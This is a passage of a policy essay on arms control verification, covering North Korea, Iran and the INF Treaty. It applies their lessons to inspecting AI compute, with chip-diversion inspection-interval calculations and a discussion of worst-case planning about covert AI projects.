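In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and arranged for a consortium to build two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. North Korea did not have to account fully for its earlier plutonium until much of the power reactor project was complete. The project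 never got that far, so the special inspection never took place.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* treats North Korea as one of four cases that might answer Iklé's question. For each case it considers, among other things, whether inducements and penalties work better together than separately. North Korea faced the threat of sanctions and received a generous offer. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental, according to Roberts. The freeze on plutonium production lasted eight years, and North Korea never completed the two larger reactors, which might have produced enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year.

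In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or reprocessing plant underground at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Yongbyon. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found an extensive but empty tunnel complex. The State Department concluded that the tunnels were poorly suited to a plutonium reactor. The suspicion may have been wrong, or North Korea may have changed its plans after the site became public. Meanwhile, North Korea was obtaining centrifuge technology, which the monitors of the plutonium freeze were not assigned to look for.

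The United States confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and the consortium stopped delivering fuel oil. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT with one day's notice, on the grounds that it had already served the other 89 days in 1993. The IAEA's Board again reported it to the Security Council, which again imposed no penalty. North Korea reprocessed the stored fuel that had been under IAEA seal and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear program.

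The whole world knew in 2003 that the inspectors had left North Korea, so better sensors would not have solved the problem. North Korea could discourage an attack by threatening Seoul and count on China to soften any penalty. It could also absorb sanctions better than most countries because it traded so little.

### Iran

The IAEA's Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, over years of unreported nuclear work, and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The Council imposed sanctions from December 2006. American and European measures later cut Iran's oil exports, on which the country depended, by about half. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to those limits, and Iran began exceeding them the next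 year.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The grounds were Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's text of a later IAEA report. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June.

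In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the "snapback" clause of the 2015 deal, which restored the old UN sanctions unless the UN Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Britain or France could veto such a vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with their own vetoes. The sanctions returned in late September, but Russia and China called the move illegal and refused to recognise the sanctions.

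A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it (Reuters). Tehran then said inspectors could visit its enrichment sites only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). In September the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). It was the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News).

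The Council was still divided. In November Iran, Russia and China jointly said that full inspections would have to wait until attacks and threats ended and there were guarantees against new ones (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, which also reports the Western statement).

By early December, inspectors had gone almost 18 months without verifying Iran's most enriched uranium, which amounted to roughly ten significant quantities. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of such material within a month.

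Military strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants far more quickly than sanctions could have, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium. It is too early to say whether the strikes prevented Iran from getting a bomb or only made its progress harder to see. Still, 21 years after the first finding, nobody had publicly shown that Iran had a weapon, whereas North Korea tested one 13 years after its first referral. Sanctions and sabotage probably contributed to the difference, and Iran's own reluctance to build a weapon may have too.

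### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States complained about a Russian cruise missile, which it did not publicly identify as the 9M729 until 2017. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres.

American intelligence later explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty let a country test a sea- or air-launched missile over long distances from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to a shorter distance. By this account, each test could look permitted on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a banned missile.

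An article in The National Interest (2014) argued against leaving the treaty over Russia's violation and proposed improving the detection and tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, which would help deny Russia any benefit. The United States tried diplomacy for several years, then imposed sanctions on two companies involved and began work on a similar missile of its own. In February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended that August. Washington also wanted to be free to match China, which the treaty had never bound.

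This was restoration in Iklé's sense, because the United States regained its freedom to build such missiles. But Russia kept the ones it had already deployed, and both countries lost a treaty that would be hard to replace. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

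### How often inspectors would have to count chips

An inspectorate for AI compute would need its own version of the significant quantity. It would have to be an amount of computing rather than a number of chips, because half as many chips can do the same training in twice the time, whereas waiting does not turn four kilograms of plutonium into eight. For example, the quantity could be $10^{26}$ operations, which about 6,300 H100s could perform in a year at the efficiency assumed earlier.

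Suppose a dangerous model needs $F$ operations, a state can remove $N$ chips from declared sites, each chip performs $r$ operations a second, and other governments need a time $R$ to respond. If the state removes the chips just after an inspection, the longest safe interval before the next one is

$$I = \frac{F}{N r} - R.$$

The table uses $r = 5 \times 10^{14}$ and allows 60 days for the response, which is quick compared with the responses to North Korea and Iran.

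| Chips removed | Time to $10^{24}$ operations | Time to $10^{26}$ operations | Longest interval for $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.3 years | 6.2 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 231 days | 171 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | None is short enough |

Under the limit of $10^{24}$ operations that Scher and colleagues propose, periodic inspections could not detect a diversion in time in any of these cases. Even with continuous monitoring, a 60-day response would come too late for any diversion of more than about 390 chips. If the limit were $10^{26}$ operations, two inspections a year would nearly be enough for a diversion of 10,000 chips.

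These intervals would also shrink as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for the same dangerous model fell 2.8-fold a year, the interval for 10,000 chips would drop from 171 days to 23 after one year, and after two years no interval would be short enough. A compute inspectorate would therefore have to revise its figures constantly, whereas the IAEA has kept the same significant quantities for decades.

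The calculation covers only chips that inspectors have already counted. Chips left out of the baseline declaration would never show up as missing, so finding them would depend mainly on intelligence. In the eight historical cases, confident detection took a median of about six years, nearly ten times as long as 10,000 chips would need to perform $10^{26}$ operations.

Governments may find it easier to shorten their response time than the interval. The parties to the hypothetical agreement in War on the Rocks decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Snapback suggests a way to do this when the suspect has a veto. Chip exports and access to foreign cloud services could stop automatically unless the other parties voted to continue them. But Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran, which shows that such a clause cannot force governments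 to carry out the penalty. A penalty that depends on a few chip-making countries would be easier to enforce, though it would do little to a state that already had enough chips to finish its training run.

### Planning for the worst case

Parties to an agreement must decide how much undetected cheating it can tolerate. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) warns against basing verification on worst-case scenarios, but recognises that governments find these harder to set aside when a technology's possible consequences are more serious. Fear of a surprise Soviet nuclear attack influenced American planning throughout the Cold War, and fears of a rival reaching superintelligence first could have a similar effect.

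The warning matters partly because no inspectorate can prove that a country has no hidden chips. A government that demands such proof will reject every agreement, including ones that would have made it safer. If it signs one anyway and assumes that its rival is cheating, it has a reason to start its own covert project. Worst-case thinking also affects how governments respond to suspected cheating, and in 2003 it helped persuade some to invade Iraq over weapons stockpiles that did not exist.

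The opposing view is that a single undetected AI project could be decisive. Roberts notes that during the Cold War it became important to distinguish militarily significant Soviet cheating from violations that mainly showed Moscow was untrustworthy. A few hidden missiles mattered little when each side had thousands. According to the article in War on the Rocks, AI may offer no such margin of safety, because a large enough lead might give one country a lasting monopoly. That country would then have little reason to accept monitoring.

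Which view is more convincing depends partly on how much capacity the agreement leaves declared developers. If they keep far more computing power than any hidden project and can resume work quickly, they have a good chance of overtaking it even if it is discovered late. Panda's advice suits that situation. If the agreement has dismantled most chips or halted research for years, a covert project could finish before anyone else was ready to respond, and planning for that case would be ordinary caution.
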